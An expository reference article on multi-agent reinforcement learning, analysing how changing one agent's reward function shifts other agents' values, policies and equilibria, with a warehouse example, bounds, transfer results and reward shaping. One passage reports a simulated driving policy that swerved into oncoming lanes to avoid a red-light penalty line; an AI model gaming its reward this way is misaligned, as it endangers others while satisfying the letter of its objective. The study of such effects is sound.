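# How changes in one agent's reward function affect the values and policies of other learning agents

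## The setting: several learners, each with its own reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a trading program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a numerical signal, and the reward function is the rule that assigns it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in one environment, where what works for each agent depends on what the others do. Since each agent's behaviour depends on its rewards, changing one agent's reward function can alter how the others behave and how much reward they collect, even if their own reward functions stay the same.

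The standard model for this setting is the Markov game, also called the stochastic game. *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (Farina, 2024) recounts that Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to extend the Markov decision process, the usual model of one agent in an environment, to several agents. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action (the actions of all agents together). It also has a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's.

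### Two robots and one aisle

Suppose two delivery robots work in the same warehouse. In every round each robot carries one parcel, and it can either drive through a narrow aisle or take the long way round. A robot that has the aisle to itself earns 3. A robot that goes round earns 2. If both enter the aisle they squeeze past each other and earn 1 each, but they knock so many boxes off the shelves that the aisle stays shut for the next round, when both have to go round. There are thus two states, aisle open and aisle shut, and the joint action determines which comes next. The game is general-sum: one robot's gain need not be the other's loss, as it would be in a zero-sum game. (The warehouse and all the values computed from it are calculations made for this reference, not published results.)

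A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. An agent's value is the expected discounted sum of its future rewards from a given state, when all agents follow their policies:

Vᵢ(s) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

where rᵢ is agent i's reward function and aₜ the joint action at step t. Take γ = 0.9. A robot that earns 3 in every round then has a value of 3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3 × 10 = 30. The factor 10 is 1/(1−γ), the effective length of the horizon, and it turns up in nearly every bound on the effects of a reward change.

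If robot 1 always uses the open aisle and robot 2 always goes round, their values are 30 and 20. An action's Q-value is the value an agent gets if it takes that action first and all agents follow their policies afterwards. For robot 2, entering the aisle once has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, compared with 20 for going round, so it does better to go round. Entering every time would reduce its value further, to 14.7.

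Going round is therefore robot 2's best response, the policy that maximises its value while the other robot's policy stays fixed. Robot 1's best response is to keep the aisle. A set of policies in which each is a best response to the others is a Nash equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, which is a looser condition, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines this for stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, and requires the condition to hold from every starting state. An exact equilibrium of this kind always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) credits this result to Fink in 1964.

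The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a game can have more than one equilibrium, and the warehouse example has another. If robot 2 takes the aisle and robot 1 goes round, neither can gain by switching, and the values are 20 and 30.

### The question

Now somebody replaces robot 2's reward function. Call the robot whose reward changes agent 2, and the one whose reward stays the same agent 1. A reward perturbation of size δ alters no single reward by more than δ:

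|r₂′(s, a) − r₂(s, a)| ≤ δ for every state s and every joint action a.

This measure of distance is the sup norm. Agent 1's reward function r₁, the rule for the next state and the discount factor all stay the same. The questions are how much each agent's value and policy can change, and where agents that learn by trial and error end up.

The size δ is a crude measure of a perturbation, because many perturbations of a given size don't change how an agent's policies rank. If robot 2's owner adds 5 to each of its rewards, then δ = 5 and the value of every policy for robot 2 rises by 50, so the ranking stays the same. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact, that a constant shift in one player's reward typically doesn't change the equilibrium strategies. A bound in terms of δ describes the worst case among perturbations of that size.

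### How the change reaches the other agent

Agent 1's value depends on its own reward function, on the rule for the next state, and on the two policies. A change in r₂ does not alter the first two, so it can affect agent 1's value only by changing agent 2's behaviour. If agent 2 keeps acting as before, agent 1's value stays the same, however large δ is. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) lists the general difficulty as non-stationarity, meaning that when one agent learns, the other agent's environment changes.

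The change in this example is deliberately large so that the steps are easy to see. Suppose robot 2 gets a battery that wears out on long drives, and its owner cuts the reward for going round from 2 to 0.5, so δ = 1.5. The values below assume that the aisle is open at the start.

| Stage | Robot 1's value | Robot 2's value |
|---|---|---|
| Old rewards; robot 1 uses the aisle, robot 2 goes round | 30 | 20 |
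| New reward for robot 2; both policies as before | 30 | 5 |
| Robot 2 switches to the aisle; robot 1 has not reacted | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| Robot 1 gives way and goes round | 20 | 30 |

In the second row, the direct effect falls only on robot 2. Robot 2's best response is now to enter the aisle even though robot 1 is in it, which reduces robot 1's value by more than half. Robot 1 then switches to going round, which recovers part of the loss. This switch also changes robot 2's problem, because the aisle is now free, and robot 2 ends with a value of 30.

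Robot 2 finishes 10 points better off even though its new reward function is nowhere higher than the old one and in places much lower. A lone agent's best achievable value can never rise when its rewards fall. Robot 2's value rises here because the lower reward makes it enter the aisle whatever robot 1 does, and robot 1 adapts.

Some designs let an agent deliberately influence other learners by giving them rewards. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) describes an agent that learns which rewards to give from how they change the recipients' behaviour and how that change affects its own return.

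### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"The effect of a reward change" can mean at least four things, and the answer for the same change can differ greatly depending on which is meant. An example of a small change is lowering robot 2's reward for going round from 2 to 1.9, so δ = 0.1.

The value of a fixed pair of policies is easiest to work out. With robot 1 in the aisle and robot 2 going round, robot 1's value stays at 30 and robot 2's falls from 20 to 19. The drop of 1 is δ/(1−γ), the per-round change times the effective horizon.

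The gain from deviating is the most that an agent could add to its value by changing its own policy while the other agent's policy stays fixed. After the small change, the gain is still zero for both robots, so the old pair of policies remains an exact equilibrium. After the large change, it is about 2.6 for robot 2, which could get 7.6 instead of 5, so the old pair is an ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least that large. The gain measures the incentive to deviate, but not where the agents would settle if they acted on it.

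The usual measure of distance between equilibrium policies is total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the warehouse, both of the equilibria described above remain equilibria after the small change. The distance between either equilibrium before the change and the same one after it is 0, but the distance between the first before the change and the second after it is 1. So "the distance between the old and the new equilibrium" has no definite meaning until we specify which equilibria we are comparing. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that in other games, arbitrarily small changes in estimated payoffs can make the selected equilibrium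 jump.

The outcome of a particular learning run depends on the starting policies, chance during exploration and the algorithm, as well as on the rewards. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, trained pairs of agents in two small grid games. In Nash Q-learning, each agent keeps Q-values for joint actions and updates them as if everyone played a Nash equilibrium. Agents that used this method were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than agents that used single-agent Q-learning in the same games. In the warehouse, two runs with identical rewards could end in opposite equilibria, so if we train once before a reward change and once after it, and the robots swap places, we can't conclude much about the reward change.

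### Where reward differences come from

The most common source of reward perturbations is probably misspecification. Designers seldom have the true objective in a form that an agent can learn from, so they train the agent on a proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says that proxy rewards come from models inferred from human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent, and from hand-written objectives. It defines a gap, the proxy reward minus the true reward for each state and action, which is a reward perturbation in the sense used here. The largest absolute gap is δ.

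Retraining also produces differences in reward functions. Suppose a company refits its reward model on new feedback, retrains agent 2, and releases it. Agent 2 now has a slightly different reward function from the version agent 1 had adapted to. When agents have different owners, each owner sets a reward function for its own purposes, often without knowing the others'.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, simulated traffic with 32 vehicles at a time on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, and drew separate reward weights for each vehicle. The weight on the penalty for hitting another vehicle came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so some drivers had a strong incentive to avoid collisions and others had almost none. Of the collisions between vehicles, 49% involved a vehicle with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of all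 pairs should contain such a vehicle (1 − 0.9², a calculation made for this reference). The other vehicle's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision is a joint effort, which limits what one driver can do alone. In the terms used above, agent 1's own reward function does little to protect it from the effects of agent 2's.

The evidence is limited because all the vehicles ran one shared policy that took each vehicle's reward weights as an input, so the experiment compares different rewards but not separate learners. *Pictura* (2026), another driving simulator, conditions its agents in a similar way. The collision weight also changed more than the reward, since a collision ended a vehicle's run only if that weight was 0.5 or more.

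The Tartu study also contains a case of misspecification. The penalty for running a red light applied when the car crossed a line in the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to avoid the line and the penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations that the researchers inspected by hand. Any oncoming car would have to cope with this behavior, however well its own reward function was written.

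### The single-agent case

For a single agent, a reward change of size δ moves the optimal Q-values by at most δ/(1−γ), a standard result given in *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025). The optimal policy has no such guarantee, because if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change can break the tie and switch the policy completely. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example, in which an agent moves on a line and its reward is c times its position x. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so the best policy reverses when c changes sign.

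But an agent that misses this reversal loses little reward. If the line runs from −1 to 1 and c moves from 0.01 to −0.01, staying at the right-hand end loses the agent only 0.02 per step. Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that, in general, the loss from optimising the wrong model is at most twice the error in the value of a fixed policy. When only the rewards differ, by at most δ, the loss is therefore at most 2δ/(1−γ). With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2, even if the two policies never choose the same action.

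The guarantee carries over to a Markov game as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, because the remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. It applies only to the agent whose reward changed. If agent 2 is nearly indifferent between two actions, switching between them barely changes its own return but may greatly change agent 1's, and no bound on the change in r₂ limits the effect on agent 1.

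## From a difference in rewards to a difference in values

A change in agent 2's rewards affects agent 2's value directly and agent 1's value indirectly, through agent 2's behaviour. Both effects have upper bounds, but the bound on the indirect effect is much larger. With γ = 0.9, changing agent 2's rewards by 1% of their range moves its value by at most 1% of the largest possible value, while a 5% shift in agent 2's behaviour can lower agent 1's value by about a third of the largest possible value.

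### When neither agent changes its policy

Take a state s and a joint action a. Agent 2's Q-value there is the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of whatever comes next:

Q₂(s, a) = r₂(s, a) + γ E[ Q₂(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the joint action that the two policies choose in it. Under the new reward function, Q₂′ obeys the same equation with r₂′ in place of r₂. The policies and the rule for the next state are the same as before, so both expectations average over the same futures. Let D be the largest gap between Q₂′ and Q₂ over all states and joint actions. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

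|Q₂′(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)| ≤ δ + γD.

This holds for every s and a, including the pair where the gap equals D. So D ≤ δ + γD, and therefore

D ≤ δ/(1−γ).

A value is an average of Q-values, so it can't change by more than this either. The argument doesn't depend on the number of agents, because two agents with fixed policies act like one agent that chooses joint actions. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) proves the same bound, by the same steps, for any policy of a single agent.

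A constant bonus of δ at every step attains the bound but doesn't change how agent 2 ranks its policies, so its incentives stay the same.

A reward change can also leave an agent's value unchanged under the current policies but give the agent a reason to change its policy. In the warehouse example, suppose robot 1 uses the aisle, robot 2 goes round, and the owner raises robot 2's reward for squeezing past robot 1 from 1 to 2.5. Robot 2 never squeezes past under its current policy, so its value stays at 20. But the Q-value of entering the aisle once rises from 19 to 20.5, so robot 2 now does better by entering (calculations made for this reference). The change in value under fixed policies is therefore a poor guide to whether the policies will stay fixed.

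### Transfer between pursuit games

*Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) states the bound for zero-sum games in which two agents take turns. One agent moves first and tries to maximise the reward; the other sees that move and tries to minimise the same reward. Lemma 1 shows that if two such games have the same transition rule and their rewards differ by at most δ, then for any pair of policies, the Q-values in the two games differ by at most δ/(1−γ).

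Amatya and colleagues use the lemma to reuse old policies when the reward function changes. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the agents. For each pair of policies, they learn the expected discounted sum of each feature. These sums are called the pair's successor features. When the weights change, multiplying the successor features by the new weights gives the pair's new Q-values without further learning. The lemma limits how far the new Q-values can be from the old ones, and they suggest using it to decide which successor features to store and which to remove.

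If there are several stored pairs, the first mover picks the action with the best worst case over both the opponent's replies and the stored pairs. Amatya and colleagues' inequality guarantees only that the result is no worse than the worst stored pair, minus a term for approximation error, although they describe the result as no worse than any stored pair. Storing another pair can therefore only weaken the guarantee. The single-agent version in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead guarantees a result at least as good as the best stored policy, up to a similar term.

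Amatya and colleagues tested their method on a pursuit game on a 5 × 5 grid, with γ = 0.9. An evader tries to reach an exit, and a pursuer tries to catch the evader. The evader's reward rises with its distance from the pursuer, falls with its distance from the exit, and includes a bonus for getting out. They trained both agents with the exit in one place, then moved it, which changed the reward function. They compared their method with minimax Q-learning, which learns Q-values on the assumption that the opponent makes the most harmful reply. They ran minimax Q-learning from scratch for each new exit.

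An episode counted as a success if the pursuer caught the evader or the evader escaped within 30 steps. The table gives results over nine starting positions before any training on the new exit. The success rates are 100% minus the published share of ties. The value gap is the distance from the values that minimax Q-learning reached after 2,000 episodes on the same exit.

| Distance of new exit from old | Success, fresh start | Success, transfer | Value gap, fresh start | Value gap, transfer |
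|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 66.7% | 100% | 0.535 | 0.070 |
| 4 cells | 88.9% | 100% | 0.900 | 0.141 |
| 5 cells | 55.6% | 100% | 0.870 | 0.621 |

The success rates are weaker evidence than the value gaps, because success only means that some agent won, and untrained agents already did so in more than half of the episodes. Transfer gave a much better starting point when the exit moved by one or four cells, and a slightly better one when it moved by five. A variant that explored more after each change did better on the farthest exit, with a value gap of 0.355.

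Further training didn't reliably help the transferred policies. For the exit four cells away, their value gap grew from 0.141 to 0.458 over 2,000 episodes. This may be partly due to the benchmark, minimax Q-learning. Amatya and colleagues point out that under minimax Q-learning the evader won from eight of the nine starting positions for every exit, even where the pursuer had the advantage.

### A missing discount factor

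Lemma 1 is correct, but the printed proof doesn't establish it. The lemma is about any pair of policies, whereas the proof starts by comparing the max-min values of the two games, each under its own optimal policies. It then takes the optimal policies of one game and compares their Q-values under the two reward functions.

Both halves of the proof end in the inequality Δ ≤ δ + Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between the Q-values being compared. This is true for any Δ, so it doesn't bound Δ. The first half omits the discount factor γ throughout, and the second half drops it in the last line. With γ restored, the inequality becomes Δ ≤ δ + γΔ and the bound follows as before. The single-agent proof in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* has the same two parts and keeps γ, so the omission is probably a slip made in adapting that proof.

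The mismatch between the lemma and its proof matters more in practice. The lemma gives δ/(1−γ), but the proof ends with 2δ/(1−γ). As in the single-agent case, the larger figure bounds the loss from keeping the old policies, which were optimal for the old rewards, under a new reward function. Half of it covers the difference between the two games' optimal values, and the other half covers the difference between the old policies' values under the two reward functions.

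For the pursuit games, the larger figure, 2δ/(1−γ), is too loose to be very useful. Moving the exit takes a bonus of at least 0.49 away from the old exit, so δ is at least 0.49 and 2δ/(1−γ) is at least 9.8 (a calculation made for this reference). This is true whether the exit moves by one cell or by five, because the sup norm does not measure how far the bonus has moved. By comparison, the largest value gap for transfer in the table is 0.621.

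### Zero-sum games after both agents adapt

The max-min half of the proof is worth repairing because, unlike the lemma, it covers the value of a zero-sum game after both agents have switched to their new optimal policies.

Suppose two payoff tables f and g differ by at most c in every entry. For any action a of the maximising agent, the worst reply under f leaves it with at most c more than the worst reply under g:

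min_b f(a, b) ≤ min_b g(a, b) + c.

This holds for every a, so it also holds after the maximising agent picks its best action in each table. Swapping f and g gives the other direction, so the two max-min values differ by at most c. Let f and g be the two games' tables of optimal Q-values at the next state. If D* is the largest gap between the two games' optimal Q-values, the same step as before gives D* ≤ δ + γD*, so D* ≤ δ/(1−γ). The argument also works if the agents move at the same time and randomise, because averaging the entries can't make a difference of c larger.

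The value of a zero-sum game is therefore as stable as the value of a fixed pair of policies, even if the optimal policies change completely. (In general-sum games, equilibrium values can jump.) But this result assumes that both agents' rewards change together and still add up to zero. If only agent 2's rewards change, the game is no longer zero-sum.

Part of the guarantee survives. The following argument is a calculation made for this reference. Let v be agent 1's value in the original zero-sum game. Agent 1's reward function hasn't changed, so it can still secure v whatever agent 2 does, and it gets at least v in any Nash equilibrium of the new game. Agent 2 could secure −v before the change, so it can secure at least −v − δ/(1−γ) under its new rewards, and it gets at least that in equilibrium. Scoring the same behaviour with agent 2's old rewards lowers this figure by at most another δ/(1−γ).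 Agent 1's value is the negative of that score, so

v ≤ agent 1's new equilibrium value ≤ v + 2δ/(1−γ).

A small change to an opponent's rewards thus can't hurt agent 1 in equilibrium and can help it only a little. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, agent 1 gains at most 0.2.

### When agent 2 changes its policy

Agent 1 has no such protection in general-sum games, or while agent 2 is still learning. How much it can lose then depends on how far agent 2's policy moves. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, agent 1 keeps its policy, and agent 2's policy moves by a total variation distance of at most d in every state.

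Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, describe each player's decision problem by averaging its costs and transition probabilities over the other players' actions. A new policy for agent 2 therefore changes both the expected rewards and the transitions in agent 1's problem. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the successor-feature proof to single-agent tasks that differ in both rewards and transitions.

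Let D now be the largest change in agent 1's value over all states. Agent 1's expected immediate reward changes by at most d, because the rewards span a range of 1. The distribution of the next state also moves by at most d. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so this changes the expected value of the next state by at most d/(1−γ). From there on agent 2 keeps following its new policy, which adds at most D. Together:

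D ≤ d + γ( d/(1−γ) + D ), and therefore D ≤ d/(1−γ)².

The horizon factor now appears twice, once because agent 2 acts differently at every step, and again because each different action can send both agents to a state where agent 1 does worse for the rest of the run.

With γ = 0.9, no value can exceed 10. If δ = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the direct effect on agent 2's value is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the effect on agent 1's value through agent 2's behaviour is at most 0.05/0.01 = 5. Changed rewards at each step account for 0.5 of that bound, and changed states account for the other 4.5.

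The worst case is somewhat better than 5. The simple bound adds a further d at every step, but the old and new runs can diverge only once. Allowing for this gives d/((1−γ)(1−γ+γd)), which is 3.45 for the same numbers (a calculation made for this reference). This bound is reached if agent 1 earns 1 per step until agent 2 first presses the wrong button, and nothing from then on. If agent 2 goes from never pressing the wrong button to pressing it 5% of the time, agent 1's value falls from 10 to 6.55. For smaller shifts the two formulas nearly agree, giving 0.1 and 0.099 at d = 0.001, so the squared factor isn't just a result of loose algebra.

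The loss is much smaller when the effects of a mistake are temporary. Suppose robot 2 in the warehouse enters the open aisle in 5% of the rounds while robot 1 is using it. Robot 1's value falls by 1.4, from 30 to 28.6 (also a calculation made for this reference). Its rewards span a range of 2, so the simple bound would allow a fall of 10. The actual fall is smaller because the aisle reopens after one round.

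Estimates by Yorulmaz and colleagues imply a similar bound for undiscounted games that last a fixed number of steps, H. A player's Q-values change by at most 2H² times the policy change, which is the absolute difference in action probabilities, summed over actions and players. This bound is also quadratic in the horizon, with H in place of 1/(1−γ), but its constant is larger than necessary. For H = 10 and one player with d = 0.05, the summed difference is 0.1 and the bound is 20, twice the largest possible total cost. Counting the steps directly gives 0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2.75 (a calculation made for this reference). They use the estimate to show how fast learning converges as the number of episodes grows, and a constant factor matters little for that purpose.

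All these figures take d as given. Because of near-ties between actions, a small δ does not guarantee a small d.

### Influence, and partners that keep changing

The bound d/(1−γ)² assumes that agent 2 can steer the next state as strongly as its policy allows. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) measures agent 2's actual influence as the largest ratio of the change in transition probabilities to the change in agent 2's policy that causes it. This influence lies between 0, where agent 2 has no effect on the next state, and 1.

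Writing I for the influence, the derivation above becomes

D ≤ d/(1−γ) + γ I d/(1−γ)².

If I = 0, the second term is zero and the bound loses one factor of 1/(1−γ). Agent 2 can still lower agent 1's reward at each step, but it can't move agent 1 into a worse state, so none of its actions has lasting effects. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 for I = 0, 1.4 for I = 0.2, and 5 for I = 1 (calculations made for this reference).

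Radanovic and colleagues use average reward rather than discounted reward, and replace the effective horizon with the mixing time, which measures how quickly the agents' current state stops depending on where they started. Their estimate for the change in Q-values has the same structure, with agent 2's policy change multiplied by its influence before entering the squared term. In the warehouse, robot 2 has an influence of 1 because it can shut the aisle whenever robot 1 is in it. The loss was still small because the state recovers quickly, which affects the mixing time but not the influence.

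Other papers single out the same quantity. Yorulmaz and colleagues report that an earlier learning guarantee by Erez and colleagues holds when agents affect one another's losses but not one another's transitions. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) allows agents to affect one another's transitions, but its bound on the agents' average incentive to deviate includes a separate term for how strongly one agent's action can shift the transition probabilities.

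Radanovic and colleagues introduced influence to study an agent whose partner keeps changing its policy over T episodes, such as an autopilot with a driver who is still getting used to it. The two agents share one reward function. Agent 1 knows the environment and sees agent 2's policy after each episode, but must commit to its own policy before it knows what agent 2 will do next. The policy change magnitude is the largest difference in any state between agent 2's policies in consecutive episodes, measured as a summed absolute difference, so d = 0.05 corresponds to a magnitude of 0.1.

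They measure success by regret, which is how much more agent 1 would have earned over all T episodes with the best single policy in hindsight, given what agent 2 actually did. Their algorithm chooses agent 1's policy from recent Q-values and averages over time windows of different lengths, so that agent 1's policy also changes gradually. If agent 2's policy change magnitude shrinks in proportion to T^(−α) for some α above 0, regret grows no faster than T^(1−3α/7), or T^(1/4) if that is larger. For α = 1 this is T^(4/7), so the average regret per episode tends to zero as T grows.

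The pair can do badly even when regret is low, because agent 2 may be playing badly. Radanovic and colleagues therefore also require a condition called smoothness, which ensures that a suitable policy for agent 1 can limit the damage from agent 2's poor choices. The joint return then approaches a fixed fraction of the best possible return. The bound also has unfavourable constants, as it grows with the sixth power of the mixing time.

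If policy changes are abrupt, with a magnitude that doesn't shrink with T, and agent 2's influence is 1, an efficient algorithm whose average regret tends to zero would also solve a version of the parity problem. In that problem, a learner has to find a hidden rule about odd and even counts from partly wrong labels, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this. The difficulty is computation rather than missing information, since agent 1 sees every policy that agent 2 has used.

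This hardness result applies to partners that may keep making large changes. If the partner makes only one large change in the same setting, agent 1 sees the new policy after one episode, computes a best response, and loses at most one episode's reward (a calculation made for this reference). So if an owner changes agent 2's reward function once, retrains it and then leaves it alone, agent 1 can adapt quickly, provided it can observe the new policy. An owner who keeps releasing very different versions of agent 2 could put agent 1 in the situation the hardness result covers.

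## How a reward change alters the incentive to deviate

How far agent 2 moves its policy depends first on whether it has an incentive to deviate. Some reward changes, including very large ones, create no new incentive. For any other change of size δ, agent 2 can gain at most 2δ/(1−γ) by deviating from an old equilibrium, and usually much less.

### Changes that leave incentives intact

Suppose robot 2's owner doubles all of the robot's rewards. The value of each of its policies doubles, so the policies rank as before and both equilibria of the warehouse game remain equilibria. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) makes the same observation about one-shot games, in which each agent acts only once. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant changes neither the equilibria nor the course of learning rules that respond only to which action is better.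 It does affect rules under which an agent picks the better action more often when the payoff difference is larger. Doubling the rewards also doubles the gain from any deviation, so ε must be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards.

Potential-based reward shaping is a less obvious case. Designers use it to give a learner hints. They assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′ they add

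γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. (This potential is a hint about states, and has nothing to do with the potential function of a game, which comes up below.) In the warehouse, let the potential be 0 when the aisle is open and −10 when it is shut. Robot 2 then pays a fine of 9 whenever the two robots collide in the aisle, and gets 10 in the next round, when the aisle reopens. Seen from the moment of the collision, the refund is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it cancels the fine exactly (a calculation made for this reference). The change has size δ = 10, more than three times the largest reward in the game, and robot 2's incentives are the same as before.

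Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that this works in any Markov game. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to

Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = −Φ(s₀),

because the potential of every state after the first enters once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts the values of all the agent's policies by the same amount. Its best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria, however many agents receive such bonuses. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which every state has the potential −c/(1−γ).

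### The same equilibria, but a different outcome

Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show this with a coordination game for two agents who share their rewards. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe route, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents then pick one of two actions, and they get 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. The three equilibria are the safe route and matching on either of the two actions.

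The agents learned by ordinary single-agent Q-learning with γ = 1. One group had no bonuses. Shaping rewarded a second group for steps towards a match and a third for steps towards a mismatch. A fourth group received a flat bonus, which was not potential-based, for entering certain states. The table gives the bonus at each of the three steps of an episode, the last of which returns the agents to the start. The per-step figures and totals were calculated for this reference from the published potentials. The last column leaves out a bonus of 5 for the start state, which the agents collect on every route.

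| Route | Reward without bonuses | Helpful shaping | Unhelpful shaping | Reward plus flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky route, actions match | 10 | +5, +5, −10 | +5, −10, +5 | 20 |
| Risky route, actions differ | −10 | +5, −10, +5 | +5, +5, −10 | 30 |
| Safe route | 9 | −5, 0, +5 | −5, 0, +5 | 9 |

The rewards from both kinds of shaping add up to zero on every route. The flat bonus makes a mismatch the outcome with the highest reward, and the agents that received the bonus learned to mismatch.

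Devlin and Kudenko ran each group 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each time. The agents settled on matching in 72% of runs without bonuses, in all runs with helpful shaping, and in none with unhelpful shaping. Agents with unhelpful shaping settled on the safe route instead, after about 10,000 episodes, whereas agents without bonuses took 29,000 to settle. The agents with unhelpful shaping never settled on the mismatch that their bonuses encouraged, because it isn't an equilibrium. They probably received the −10 so often early on that agent 1 stopped choosing the risky route before they had learned to match.

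Shaping has this effect because it is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. Wiewiora proved that a shaped Q-learner behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose Q-values start out higher by Φ(s), and Devlin and Kudenko extend the proof to several agents. In a single-agent problem, the initial Q-values affect only how long learning takes, but when there are several equilibria, they can affect which one the agents end up in. Agent 1 is affected even if only agent 2 gets the bonuses, because agent 2 explores differently and agent 1 learns from what agent 2 does. Both agents were shaped in this experiment, so it doesn't isolate that case. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes, de Cote and Littman that comes closer, in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

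### Bonuses that depend on what the other agent does

In a one-shot game, giving agent 2 a bonus that depends only on agent 1's action also leaves agent 2's incentive to deviate unchanged, because agent 2 can't affect the bonus. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) calls two games that differ only by such bonuses strategically equivalent, since they have the same best responses and Nash equilibria. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) adds the converse, that if every deviation brings the same gain in two games, they differ only by such bonuses.

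The bonuses can still determine whether an equilibrium is a good outcome. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Both defect in equilibrium, although both would be better off cooperating. Deducting 4 from each player whenever the other cooperates leaves defecting better by the same margins, but mutual defection now gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each −1, so the equilibrium has become the best outcome for both (a calculation made for this reference). *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves that two games can share all their equilibria and differ in whether those equilibria are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

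In a Markov game, such a bonus can change incentives because agent 2's action now may affect what agent 1 does later. In the warehouse example, once robot 2's reward for going round is cut to 0.5, it does better to enter the aisle even when robot 1 is in it (7.6 against 5). Suppose the owner then gives robot 2 a bonus of 1 in every round in which robot 1 uses the aisle. Robot 2 can't affect the bonus in the current round, but if it enters, the aisle is shut in the next round, so robot 1 can't use it and robot 2 loses that round's bonus. Going round is now worth 15 and entering 12.9, so robot 2 stays out. Any bonus above 0.56 would be enough to keep it out (calculations made for this reference).

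The one-shot result still holds if agent 2 has no influence on the next state, because with agent 1's policy fixed, the stream of bonuses is the same whatever agent 2 does. It also holds if agent 1 acts the same way in every state. Outside these cases, rewarding agent 2 for agent 1's behaviour also gives agent 2 an incentive to reach the states in which agent 1 behaves that way.

### Measuring a change by its effect on incentives

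These examples show why the sup norm is a poor measure of how much a reward change matters strategically. Candogan and colleagues use a different one, the maximum pairwise difference. Take two joint actions a and b that differ only in agent 2's part. The gain to agent 2 from switching from a to b is u₂(b) − u₂(a) under the old payoffs and u₂′(b) − u₂′(a) under the new ones. The pairwise difference is the amount by which this gain has changed,

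| [ u₂′(b) − u₂′(a) ] − [ u₂(b) − u₂(a) ] |,

and the maximum pairwise difference is the largest such figure over all players and all switches by a single player.

Equilibria and many learning rules depend on payoffs only through these gains from deviating. If every player gets an extra 1 for every outcome, the sup norm of the change is 1, but the maximum pairwise difference is 0. If the sup norm is δ, the maximum pairwise difference can be at most 2δ, which happens when one payoff in a comparison rises by δ and the other falls by δ. One of Candogan and colleagues' examples reaches this limit. Every payoff in a game with two actions per player changes by exactly 1, and the column player's gain from one switch falls from 6 to 4, so the maximum pairwise difference is 2.

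The measure changes when payoffs are rescaled, even though rescaling does not change the equilibria. When Candogan and colleagues search for the nearest game of a convenient type, they account for this by first allowing each player's payoffs to be multiplied by a weight of at least 1. Without that lower bound, one could shrink all payoffs towards zero and make any two games look alike.

Guo and colleagues extend the measure to Markov games by comparing the values of whole policies from every starting state. In the warehouse, with robot 1 in the aisle, entering at every opportunity used to be worth 5.3 less to robot 2 than going round. After the cut from 2 to 0.5, it is worth 2.6 more, so the pairwise difference for this switch is 7.9 (a calculation made for this reference). Of that, 5.3 offsets robot 2's old preference for going round, and only the remaining 2.6 is an incentive to deviate.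 For potential-based shaping, the maximum pairwise difference is 0, however large the potentials are.

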